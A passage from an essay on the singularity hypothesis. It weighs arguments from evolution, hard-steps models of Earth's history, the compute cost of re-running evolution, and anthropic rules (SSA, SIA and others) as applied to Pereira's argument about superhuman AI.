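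*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic feedback, in which more output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. This answers the view that diminishing returns or bottlenecks make an explosion impossible. Thorstad doesn't hold that view, and could reply that the result depends on whether automation will be that fast.

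*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* holds that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improving machines could still quickly bring changes large enough to matter for safety.

### Slow growth may be enough

Thorstad says that his objections don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not be a great obstacle to research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know now. A machine slightly better than the best humans at everything may be only a hop beyond one that matches them. If a machine matched the best humans and then improved by 2% a year, it would be superhuman within the first year and twice as good after 35 years, though this growth would be too slow to count as an explosion. His case therefore gives us good reason to doubt that AI++ will arrive within months, but hardly any reason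 to doubt that modestly superhuman AI is possible.

It also gives little support to Pereira, who concludes that we will probably never create AI++, not just that we will create it slowly. Even 350 years is very short compared with the whole of history, past and future, from which he samples. Diminishing returns would help him only if they kept progress below some limit, as they do when the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and transistors shows that progress is becoming more expensive, but not that it is approaching a limit.

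## Whether evolution's success shows that intelligence can be engineered

The brain shows that matter can think, but not that people could ever find a design that works. Evolution did arrive at one, without foresight and without understanding anything it produced. Moravec and Chalmers both see this as grounds for confidence, since engineers can plan and evolution can't. Shulman and Bostrom sum up Chalmers's version in three lines:

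1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Premise 2 holds only if evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and if engineers can then produce it without too much trouble. Either condition could be false.

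Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, supports the case for human engineers by listing fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which people mastered and evolution never did. Evolution can only build on small changes that already help an organism survive, whereas people can work from a theory. He therefore treats the difficulty evolution had with a problem as an upper limit on the difficulty people will have. But evolution produced living cells from simple chemicals, which nobody has yet done. It also had billions of years and a vast number of organisms to work with; about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. Shulman and Bostrom accept that optimism about engineers needs separate support, and that someone optimistic enough about them wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

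They spend most of their paper on whether intelligence was hard for evolution.

### What our own existence can't tell us

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom apply this selection effect, which Bostrom had pointed out earlier, to argue that we can't tell from our own existence how hard intelligence is to evolve. Our existence is compatible with Hard Intelligence, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves by a fluke on one planet in 10^1000. It is also compatible with what they call Non-hard Intelligence, the hypothesis that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that intelligence evolves on most planets with life.

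The astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire rejects this kind of reasoning in the case of life itself, as *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) explains. He argues that we should judge old evidence as if we didn't have it yet. Before life appeared on Earth, its appearance was more probable if life starts easily, so he counts its appearance as evidence that life starts easily. That would be right for a planet chosen in advance, but nobody chose Earth before it had observers, and we would call any planet that had produced us our own. Whitmire's rule multiplies the odds by the same factor as the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), so it will probably persuade the same people.

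SIA favours hypotheses with more observers, so it strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence, which puts about 10^1000 times as many people in our position. Someone who began with even odds should end at 10^1000 to 1 in its favour. If biologists then found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to 1, the odds against Hard Intelligence would still be 10^976 to 1.

Shulman and Bostrom think SIA may favour a middling difficulty, where intelligence takes several billion years to evolve but arrives fairly reliably, rather than the easiest evolution imaginable. Our planet was about 4.5 billion years old when people appeared. If intelligence usually arose within a few hundred million years, more planets would have it, but it would arise this late on fewer of them, so fewer observers would see what we see. Shulman and Bostrom also recognise that many people will object to a rule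 that answers a question about biology with almost no biological evidence.

The argument is harder to make under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which gives weight only to evidence that our existence doesn't guarantee. For example, suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers like us. Finding echolocation in bats and dolphins makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one, because people could have evolved on a planet without it. We can use the brains of animals that are not our ancestors as evidence in the same way, but not human brains, because people couldn't have evolved on a planet without intelligence.

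### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Our line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants also use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

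The observation selection effect guarantees only that learning and tool use evolved among our own ancestors. If these abilities had needed a fluke, we should expect to be the only clever animals. Because other animals are clever too, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution can get from a worm's nervous system to something like a crow's without extraordinary luck.

Recent work on bird brains strengthens this. Both birds and mammals have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cortex. If they had inherited its circuits from a shared ancestor, those circuits would have needed to evolve only once. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) compares how these circuits develop in chickens, lizards and mice. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, develop in much the same way in all three, but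 most excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, develop differently. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al., 2025) also reports that birds share most of their types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on both studies, says in a statement from the research centre Achucarro that most excitatory neurons evolved "in new and different ways in each species". Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that birds and mammals probably evolved complex circuits independently.

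The two designs also seem to work about equally well. According to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots perform about as well as chimpanzees on cognitive tests, even though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs 400.

This evidence doesn't rule out luck that all these animals share. They all have neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, and they all live on the same planet. The asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs may have helped both crows and elephants. Other shared luck could be much harder to spot. Eyes evolved separately in many kinds of animal, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor may have made large brains possible later.

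There is also no second example of human-level intelligence, so the step from crow to human might be the hard one. But this is only weak evidence, since the first species to develop technology tends to take over the planet. Other kinds of human did exist, and our ancestors may have helped to wipe them out. Perhaps most civilisations have no equals on their planet for the same reason.

A different worry is that the cleverness of crows and octopuses may not be a step towards general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with a chess program, which beats everyone at chess but can't easily learn anything else. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the popular idea that various lineages have independently enlarged a general-purpose computer in the brain, separate from the senses and the body. If these lineages instead evolved skills suited to their particular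 bodies and ways of life, they are weaker evidence that general intelligence is easy to reach.

### Carter's argument from timing

The timing of our appearance is the other evidence that selection doesn't guarantee. In 1983 Brandon Carter used it to argue that intelligence is rare. Let T be the average time intelligence would take to evolve on a planet like ours if the planet stayed habitable forever. Biology determines T, while the planet's star determines how long the planet stays habitable. Carter saw no reason why these two times should be similar, so T is probably either much shorter than the habitable period or much longer. If T were much shorter, intelligence would have evolved while Earth was young. It didn't, so T is probably much longer, in which case most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

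Suppose you start with a 45% probability that T is much shorter, 10% that it is similar and 45% that it is much longer. If you then rule out the first possibility, the probabilities of the other two rise to 18% and 82%.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire 2025) tests the assumption that unrelated times rarely match. Of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 38 lie between 0.1 and 10 years, so a random half-life has about a 1% chance of falling within a factor of ten of one year. The average across three such examples was 2.6%. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe, and nobody knows whether the time needed to evolve intelligence could vary nearly as much. The narrower its possible range, the less surprising a match would be. Brewer and colleagues regard our late appearance as only weak evidence that life rarely develops into intelligence.

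### Five locks and one hour

If Carter is right, our ancestors got through one or more hard steps, transitions that would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Hanson illustrates how such steps would look in hindsight with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Somebody has to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Without a deadline, you could guess from a list of the times taken which lock was which.

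Now suppose everyone has one hour to open all five locks, and you hear only about the people who succeed. In Hanson's example, one of them took about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to the two easiest locks, but you can't tell the other three apart, even though one of those locks is a hundred times harder than another. If a lock took a million years to open on average, the rare person who opened it within the hour would still have taken about 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

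A hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the habitable period. On planets where all *n* of them happen, their times are therefore spread like *n* darts thrown at random at that period. The last step falls within the first fraction *x* of the period only if every dart lands there, and the chance of that is

x × x × … × x = x^n

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should stay habitable for a little over a billion more, so we appeared about 80% of the way through that span.

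| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing in the first 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

Shulman concludes that there were probably no more than seven steps, though seven would have a 21% chance, which is not small, and even ten would have 11%. We can rule out hundreds of steps, and therefore reject the idea that a long run of lucky accidents sped up our evolution throughout.

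However, the probabilities in the table don't depend on how hard each step is. A single hard step has the same 80% chance of coming that early whether its chance of happening at all was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10^1000. So the timing counts against some versions of Hard Intelligence, but not against the version in which evolution needed one extremely unlikely step.

### Were there any hard steps?

Carter said it was hard to think why intelligence should have arrived late if it evolves easily. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, think an obvious reason is that the early atmosphere had too little oxygen for humans. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so people couldn't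 have lived here for the first 91% of the planet's history. If Earth stays suitable for another billion years, we appeared less than a third of the way through the period when we could have appeared, which isn't late.

Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals, and of human beings. People suspect these partly because each seems to have happened only once, but there are other possible explanations for that. The first organisms to make a breakthrough may have prevented others from repeating it, by occupying the niche or by destroying the conditions that made it possible. For example, life probably began without oxygen in the air, and its descendants then added oxygen. Or a breakthrough may have happened several times, with only one group of descendants surviving. Biologists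 long believed that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent light-harvesting part only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out early on, we would probably never have known about this second case.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, only to have offered an alternative that scientists can test.

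Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any one of these transitions might have been waiting for the right conditions, but objects that this doesn't explain why they are spread so evenly through Earth's history. Nor does it explain why the average gap between the five candidates, 0.84 billion years, is close to the roughly one billion years Earth has left. Hard steps would make both facts unsurprising, since their timing would resemble randomly thrown darts, which leave gaps of the same average length everywhere, including after the last one. Hanson thinks the pattern would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps.

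The even spacing of the candidate steps is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Several authors, including the Earth scientist Andrew Watson, use even spacing as one test for choosing candidates, so the resulting lists will naturally look evenly spaced. The model also doesn't predict particularly even gaps in any single case, because randomly timed steps often fall close together.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but accepts that the planet also caused delays. Photosynthesis, for instance, had been producing oxygen for about half a billion years before much of it built up in the air. He supposes that no further step can happen during such a delay. If the habitable period lasts *H* years and the delays add up to *D*, the last of *n* hard steps happens on average at

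(n × H + D) ÷ (n + 1)

If *H* is 5.7 billion years and there are no delays, four steps put our arrival at 4.56 billion years, which is about right. With delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit is between two and three steps. One of these steps is the origin of human beings, and Watson's best candidates for the others are photosynthesis and complex cells.

Astronomers may be able to settle part of this. If photosynthesis was a hard step, hardly any other planets should have air rich in oxygen made by living things. If Mills and colleagues are right, such air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson warns that oxygen can also build up without life, so astronomers should look for gases such as methane alongside it.

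### Luck that an engineer could ignore

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to an engineer, who already has computers and electricity and doesn't need to invent photosynthesis or the complex cell. Shulman and Bostrom ask instead whether evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from nervous systems to people.

If there were five hard steps and the last was our own arrival, the chance that any of the other four happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about half a percent. So there was probably at most one hard step in that time, though there may well have been one. Watson thinks there was, because he sees no reason why a species with technology couldn't have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. Mills and colleagues are doubtful, since other animals show nearly every ability that seems to underlie our technology, if to a lesser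 degree. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) identifies symbolic language as a bottleneck. If language was the hard step, engineers can skip it too, because they can train a machine on what people have already written.

Shulman and Bostrom describe another kind of luck that would be almost undetectable. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one kind in a billion can ever evolve into anything like a human brain, and whichever kind appears first keeps out the rest. On the lucky planets, the timing of evolution would be the same as if no luck had been involved. These planets would have clever animals too, because those animals would have inherited the right kind of nervous system. Neither the timing nor the clever animals can therefore rule out this kind of luck. Hanson calls this kind of transition a "try-once" step, since each planet has only one chance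 at it.

Even if neurons were very unlikely to evolve, engineers can study the ones that exist, and copying a design may be easier than finding it. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that we can't understand a brain well enough to copy what matters in it, but that objection applies equally if brains evolve easily. Evolutionary luck is therefore a serious problem mainly for engineers who plan to search for intelligence blindly, as evolution did.

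### What it would cost to run evolution again

Some people have proposed almost exactly that. Engineers would write a program that makes random changes to simulated creatures, keeps the ones that do best, and repeats this until something intelligent emerges. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to match what evolution had available:

- There are about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, insects have 10^24 neurons in total. Allowing ten times as many for all animals together gives 10^25.
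- Simulating one neuron for one second takes anywhere from about one operation, in a very crude model, to about 10^10 in a very detailed one.
- Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To get through a billion years in one, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life.

They calculate that the whole project would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second for a year, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in total, since a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds. Multiplying the figures above gives 10^34 operations a second at the low end, so their lower figure seems to be about a thousand times too small.

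Training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to outside estimates. That is one of the largest training runs with a publicly available estimate. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but companies rarely publish the numbers. Even the low estimate for evolution is about 600 billion times as large. At a trillion operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of a good AI chip, that much computation would use as much energy as the whole world uses in about 500,000 years.

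Engineers could use less computation than a full simulation of evolution, because much of natural selection went into traits such as resistance to parasites and none of it was aimed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and admit that they can't say which. Saving 5 orders of magnitude from the low estimate leaves a project several million times the size of Grok 4's training, while saving 25 from the high estimate leaves one slightly smaller than Grok 4's. If Hard Intelligence is true, even a perfect re-run of Earth's history would almost certainly fail, and engineers would have to simulate a vast number of planets.

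But the leading AI systems aren't built by simulating evolution. Suppose a network has a billion adjustable numbers. An evolutionary program changes some of them at random and runs a test that shows only whether the result is better or worse. The usual training method, gradient descent, uses each error to calculate which way to adjust all billion numbers, with only about three times as much computation as running the network once. Language models also learn from text written by people, so they can pick up the results of human thinking without repeating the evolution that made it possible.

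The amount of computation needed to re-run evolution is therefore a serious objection to building AI that way, but hardly an objection to training. It also doesn't show that training will reach human level, which depends on what a network can learn from the data and rewards that engineers give it.

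## Which rule to use when reasoning from one's own existence

The choice between the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) affects what we can learn from evolution, and it matters even more to Pereira's argument. Adding SIA to his rule, SSSSA, changes the answer.

### Two worlds

In one possible world, people have 1 unit of experience and there are no AI++s. In another, the same people have the same 1 unit, and AI++s have another 999. You start by giving the two worlds even odds, then take into account that you are human.

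Under Pereira's rule, the chance of being human is 1 in the first world and 1/1,000 in the second, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the first. SIA makes an earlier adjustment. The second world contains 1,000 times as much experience, so it starts out 1,000 times as likely, before you consider what kind of mind you are. Then

odds on the first world = (1 to 1) × (1 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 1/1,000) = 1 to 1

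Under SIA, it makes no difference whether the AI++s have 999 units or a trillion. SIA gives the larger world more weight, which cancels the effect of our being less typical of it, just as it cancelled the doomsday shift. Only the number of people in our position affects the result, and that number is the same in both worlds.

The cancellation holds even if AI++s replaced us. Suppose the second world had only a tenth as many people over the whole of history. Knowing only that you are human would then count against that world by a factor of ten, even under SIA. But you also know that you live in the early 21st century, which is the same in both worlds, so the odds return to 1 to 1.

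Pereira's argument should therefore not change how likely a follower of SIA thinks AI++ is. They may still have other reasons to think it very unlikely.

### When there are simulated people

SIA is neutral only if both worlds contain the same number of people in our position. Advanced AI would make it easier to create large populations of simulated people in that position, so Shulman and Bostrom think SIA favours the view that advanced AI is feasible.

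SIA turns even a small suspicion that we are simulated into near certainty. Suppose you assign a 0.1% probability to somebody running a million simulations of 21st-century Earth with conscious inhabitants. If those simulations exist, about a million times as many people are in our position as there would be without them. SIA therefore multiplies the odds by a million, from 1:999 to about 1,000:1, which raises the probability to 99.9%.

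SIA also favours worlds where computing power is nearly unlimited, even if you initially thought them very unlikely. It therefore doesn't support the view that superhuman AI cannot be built, and anyone who holds that view has to explain why they give those worlds so little weight.

But this reasoning is about what someone somewhere can build, not what we will build, and the simulators might live under different physical laws. A rule that raises a probability from 0.1% to 99.9% without any new observation is also suspect.

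### The share of civilisations that build it

Someone who rejects SIA needn't become as confident as Pereira's argument may suggest. A simple model, which is not Pereira's own, uses the formula that Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin applied to large civilisations. Let *r* be the share of civilisations that create dominant AI, and suppose each such AI has a million times as much experience as a human civilisation. If nothing distinguishes our civilisation from the others, the probability that it will create dominant AI is the average value of *r*. For someone who starts with no idea of the share, this probability falls from 50% to about 7%, as before, but other starting views give very different results.

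| Starting view of *r* | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Either no civilisation does it or all of them do, with even odds | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Each tenfold range between one in a billion and 1 is equally likely | 0.05 | 0.000002 |

The first two people both began at 50%, but one ends at 7% and the other at one in a million. The first initially gave only a one-in-a-million chance that *r* was below one in a million. The evidence strongly favours such tiny values, but their low starting probability counts against them. The second person had put half their probability on *r* being zero, so the evidence could move nearly all of their probability to zero.

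The first person's median is about 0.001, so they now think it as likely as not that fewer than one civilisation in a thousand creates dominant AI. They still give a 5% chance that more than half do.

Pereira's argument therefore has the most effect on people who think that AI++ is either impossible or inevitable. It has much less effect on someone who thinks the outcome depends on each civilisation's politics and luck, and who has no idea how often each outcome occurs. Under SIA, none of the three averages changes, because the number of people in our position doesn't depend on *r*.

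### Random or guaranteed

Olum makes his main case for SIA in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. He imagines a large pool of volunteers, each in a separate waiting room. An experimenter tosses a coin, then fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails.

In one version, she picks her subjects at random from the pool. If she picks you, the coin probably landed tails, because that made you 100 times as likely to be picked. If you then find you are in one of the first ten rooms, the odds return to even. In the other version, she decided in advance to include you however the coin lands. Being picked is then no evidence about the coin, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 99% likely.

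Olum expects everyone to agree about both versions, and the dispute is over which one resembles coming into existence. He chooses the first, because in the second only you and at most nine other people had a guaranteed place. If a thousand people are in the rooms, most of them can't reason as you do. To apply the second version to your own existence, you would have to believe that the world was bound to contain you in particular.

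He also finds a strange jump in the probabilities SSA gives. Suppose a coin toss creates ten billion people on tails and a smaller, known number on heads. Before you learn anything about your room, SSA gives heads a probability of one half whether that number is a billion, a thousand or one. If the number is zero, the probability drops to zero, because you exist. Under SIA, the probability falls smoothly as the number shrinks.

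These are good reasons to prefer SIA. But the volunteers exist before the experiment begins, as in Olum's example of groups of 10 and 1,000, so it isn't obvious that we can use either version to decide what to believe about our own existence.

Burock makes a related point with an example about wolves. Suppose a forest is equally likely to contain a pack of five wolves or a pack of ten, and somebody is certain to show you a wolf. You learn nothing about the pack's size from seeing it. But if both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to come from the larger pack. Statisticians can choose the right calculation because they know how the wolf came to be seen. Burock thinks nobody knows the equivalent fact about observers, and that a special rule for observers can't supply it. If he is right, Pereira's argument doesn't yield a particular probability.

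Brewer and colleagues defend sampling against this kind of doubt by imagining a professor who writes a program that will draw conclusions from its user's memories. For any given number of observers in the universe, the professor can't predict which of them will run the program. This is a fair defence of treating yourself as a random draw from the observers who exist, but it doesn't settle whether your existence is evidence that there are many of them.

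### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is set in the year 2100. Physicists have two theories left, which they consider equally good. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment that will decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother because, by SIA, the second theory is already a trillion times as likely as the first.

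Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories start out equally probable, but he doubts that they do. Suppose a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises to give you ten tomorrow. If you care only about the expected payoff and refuse, you must think the chance of payment is below 10%. If you also refuse when he promises ten million, you must think the chance is below one in ten million. Your trust falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and Olum suggests that our initial belief in a universe should likewise fall as its size grows.

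Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, answer that scientists prefer theories with fewer assumptions, not theories with less matter in them, and that most cosmologists are willing to believe in an infinite universe. They also describe a second case, in which the theories agree about the size of the universe but one puts a trillion times as many observers in it, so a penalty for size can't offset the difference. The philosopher starts out a trillion to one in favour of the crowded theory and bets on it. The experiment goes against him, with a one-in-a-million chance that the result is misleading. He still favours the crowded theory by a million to one, so he gladly makes the same bet again.

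Most people will agree that the philosopher in Bostrom's story is making a fool of himself. But a philosopher who follows Pereira's rule can be equally presumptuous. Suppose engineers have two equally good theories of machine learning. Under one, training leads to AI++s that will have all but a trillionth of the experience there ever is. Under the other, training stalls at human level. The philosopher tells the engineers that the odds are a trillion to one that training will stall. If an equally reliable experiment then indicates that it won't, he still puts the odds of stalling at a million to one in favor. So someone who rejects SIA because of Bostrom's story has a similar reason to be wary of Pereira's argument.

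SIA also has a problem with infinite worlds. Shulman and Bostrom note that if you give any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA implies certainty that you live in such a world. Ćirković objects that this rules out every finite theory of the universe before any observations are made. SIA also can't compare two infinite worlds by counting, since both have infinitely many people in our position. A defender of SIA can instead compare the number of such people in a given volume. If that density is the same with or without AI++s, Pereira's argument still has no force, but the defender needs a new rule to get this answer.

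Astronomy provides some weak tests. Ćirković warned that SIA might mislead astronomers because it favours theories in which planets are common, while early evidence suggested that stars with planets were chemically unusual. Planets have since turned out to be common around ordinary stars. This supports SIA only slightly, because many astronomers expected it without using any such rule.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) suggests that SIA conflicts with what we see, because SIA leads us to expect a crowded universe and the sky looks empty. On this view, followers of SIA need something that suppresses observers, such as the destructive "infection" in the paper's model. But SIA counts only people who see what we see, so it is compatible with there being many civilisations even though the sky looks empty, as Grace's late-filter argument showed.

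### Adam, Eve and the world government

The main scientific argument for SSA, which Olum illustrated with the Higgs particle, is that we can't test theories of a very large universe without some such rule. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, adds that you can still treat yourself as a random sample after you learn who you are. A ball drawn at random from an urn is still a random draw after you read its number. Pereira's argument depends on this point because its readers already know they are human.

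Bostrom then describes some consequences that are very hard to believe. Adam and Eve are the first two people. They know that if Eve becomes pregnant, God will expel them from Eden and they will have ten billion descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry, because if they have those descendants, the chance that a random person would be one of the first two is one in five billion, and if they have none, it is 1. Suppose that, on medical grounds, the chance of pregnancy is one half. By SSA, the odds against pregnancy are then five billion to one.

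In another version, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve have a foolproof way to conceive a child, and they firmly resolve to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The chance of such a deer appearing on an ordinary morning is one in ten thousand. By the same reasoning, the odds are now about 500,000 to 1 in favor of one appearing. Eve can also use the trick to "choose" the top card of a deck that Adam shuffled earlier that morning.

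In a modern version, which Ćirković quotes from Bostrom, a world government called UN++ expects a series of nearby gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. It decides that after each burst it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans by some large factor. If a single burst would lead to a thousandfold increase, SSA lowers the chance of that burst from 90% to 0.9%.

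Bostrom denies that SSA gives Adam magical powers. SSA gives Adam a reason to expect a deer if he makes the resolution. But Bostrom says that if Adam doesn't make it, it is false that a deer would have come if he had. Olum finds this strange and thinks it simpler to reject the reasoning. SIA gives the ordinary answers in all these cases, by the same cancellation as before.

Pereira's rule has the same kind of consequence. If a company resolved to build vast numbers of AI++s unless a fair coin landed heads, and nothing could stop it, the company should expect heads. Pereira could reply that something could always stop it. Suppose the colonies in the UN++ example have only an even chance of being built. The chance of the burst then falls from 90% to 82%, not to 0.9%, because we mostly doubt that the colonies will be built. Similarly, we would mostly doubt that the company's plan will succeed,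 and would still think heads nearly as likely as tails. That makes SSA less bizarre in practice, but it still gives an absurd answer when the plan is certain to succeed.

SSA's dependence on the reference class is another problem. Olum imagines a version of God's Coin Toss in which tails adds 990 chimpanzees to the ten humans. Under SSA, the humans can't say how the coin probably landed until they have decided whether they could have been chimpanzees. Pereira's argument depends in the same way on whether you could have been an AI.

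### Ways of avoiding both rules

Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA, and they reject SSA as a general rule. They prefer Bostrom's theory of observer-moments, in which a person's reference class can change with what they know. Someone in the 21st century can therefore leave out the observer-moments of AI++s, in which case being human is no evidence against AI++s. But someone else may include those observer-moments. Bostrom and Ćirković call the doomsday argument inconclusive for this kind of reason, and they would have to say the same of Pereira's argument.

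The statistician Radford Neal proposed full non-indexical conditioning in 2006. Under this rule, you take into account everything you know, including all your memories, but only as evidence that *somebody* has exactly these memories. If each person has a tiny chance of having them, the probability that somebody does is proportional to the number of people like you. AI++s don't have your memories, so adding them doesn't change this probability, and Pereira's argument fails under this rule.

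Brewer and colleagues object that Neal's method exaggerates how common life is, much as SIA does. Suppose you don't know how often life begins on suitable planets or how often it leads to observers, and you treat every tenfold range of each probability as equally likely. Under Neal's method, your existence alone then makes you 99.9% sure that life begins on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

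The proposed alternative, full indexical conditioning, adds a step by multiplying the probability that somebody with your memories exists by the chance that a random observer would be that person. Doubling the number of observers in a universe doubles the first probability and halves the second, so you can infer from your existence only that at least one observer was likely to arise somewhere.

What you *are* is still evidence about proportions. One example is Alice, who was born in Wales and doesn't know how its population compares with that of the United States. If she starts by treating every possible Welsh share of the combined population as equally likely, her being born in Wales raises the probability that it is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. Wales is actually smaller, but a little real information about the two countries would soon correct her estimate.

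Brewer and colleagues apply this to minds and conclude that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans are a large share of all conscious beings. Pereira's argument therefore still works under their rule, though only weakly for someone who, like Alice, starts with an open mind about the share. It isn't weak for everyone, because in the two-worlds example it shifts the odds by a factor of 1,000, the same as under SSA. They also think the reference class must be at least as wide as the question, so anyone who asks what share of conscious minds are human can't leave out conscious AIs to escape the conclusion.

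*The Table of Sampling Assumptions in Anthropics* summarizes Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory as acting to produce the best overall result without updating on where you find yourself. The theory sets aside the question of how probable your own position is, and what you should do then depends on what you care about.

Suppose every person in the two worlds above can stake some wellbeing on a bet that returns 1 unit if AI++s come to dominate. Everyone who reasons alike will make the same choice, and you start with even odds between the worlds. If you care about *total* wellbeing, you should stake up to half a unit, since as many people gain in one world as lose in the other. If you care about *average* wellbeing across all minds, weighted by size, you should stake at most 1/1,001 of a unit, because the gain in the AI++ world is spread over 1,000 times as much experience. Someone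 who cares about the total therefore bets as a follower of SIA would, and someone who cares about the average bets as a follower of Pereira would, but neither has learned anything about whether engineers can build AI++. On Armstrong's approach, Pereira's argument can affect how some people should bet, but it is not evidence about the future.

### Not knowing which rule is right

*The Table of Sampling Assumptions in Anthropics* lists averaging the rules' results as one option for someone who can't decide between them. Suppose you start with a 50% probability that AI++s will come to dominate, and SSSSA would reduce this to almost zero. If you give SSSSA a 30% chance of being the right rule and think the other rules leave the probability unchanged, the weighted average is about 35%.

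With this method, your confidence in the rule limits how far the probability can fall. Even if AI++s would have a trillion times as much experience as we do, the probability would stay at about 35%. Refining the estimates of how large AI++s' minds would be therefore does little to strengthen Pereira's argument, and strengthening it would take better reasons to accept SSSSA.

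## Whether artificial minds count as observers, and for how much

Pereira's argument works only if AI++s count as observers. He writes that *if* AI++ is conscious, we would expect its mind to be far larger than ours. His three numbered premises don't include this condition, but the second depends on it, because machines without experience can't have most of the experience that ever occurs.

In the two-world example, people had 1 unit of experience and the AI++s in the second world had 999. If those AI++s behave the same way but feel nothing, the 999 becomes 0. The chance of being human is then 1 in both worlds, so finding that you are human doesn't change the odds of which world you are in.

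Conscious machines might also fall outside the reference class, but limiting the class to observers who can understand anthropic arguments wouldn't exclude a conscious AI++, which would presumably understand those arguments better than we do. Standish mentions this limit, though he prefers to admit everything conscious. It would exclude worms and ants, which would solve the puzzle about animals without any weighting by size.

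### The argument in reverse

An argument that has circulated on internet forums holds that if machines fill the future, they probably won't be conscious. It reasons that if conscious machines were going to fill the future, any given observer should expect to be one of them, and we aren't.

Three people with different (invented) starting views can illustrate how this relates to Pereira's conclusion. Suppose that human-like minds have a millionth of all experience if conscious AI++s take over, and nearly all of it otherwise.

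| Future | Undecided | Sure that AI++ is coming | Sure that AI++s would be conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI++s | 50% → 67% | 2% → 4% | 50% → 98% |
| AI++s take over and feel nothing | 25% → 33% | 49% → 96% | 1% → 2% |
| AI++s take over and are conscious | 25% → 0% | 49% → 0% | 49% → 0% |

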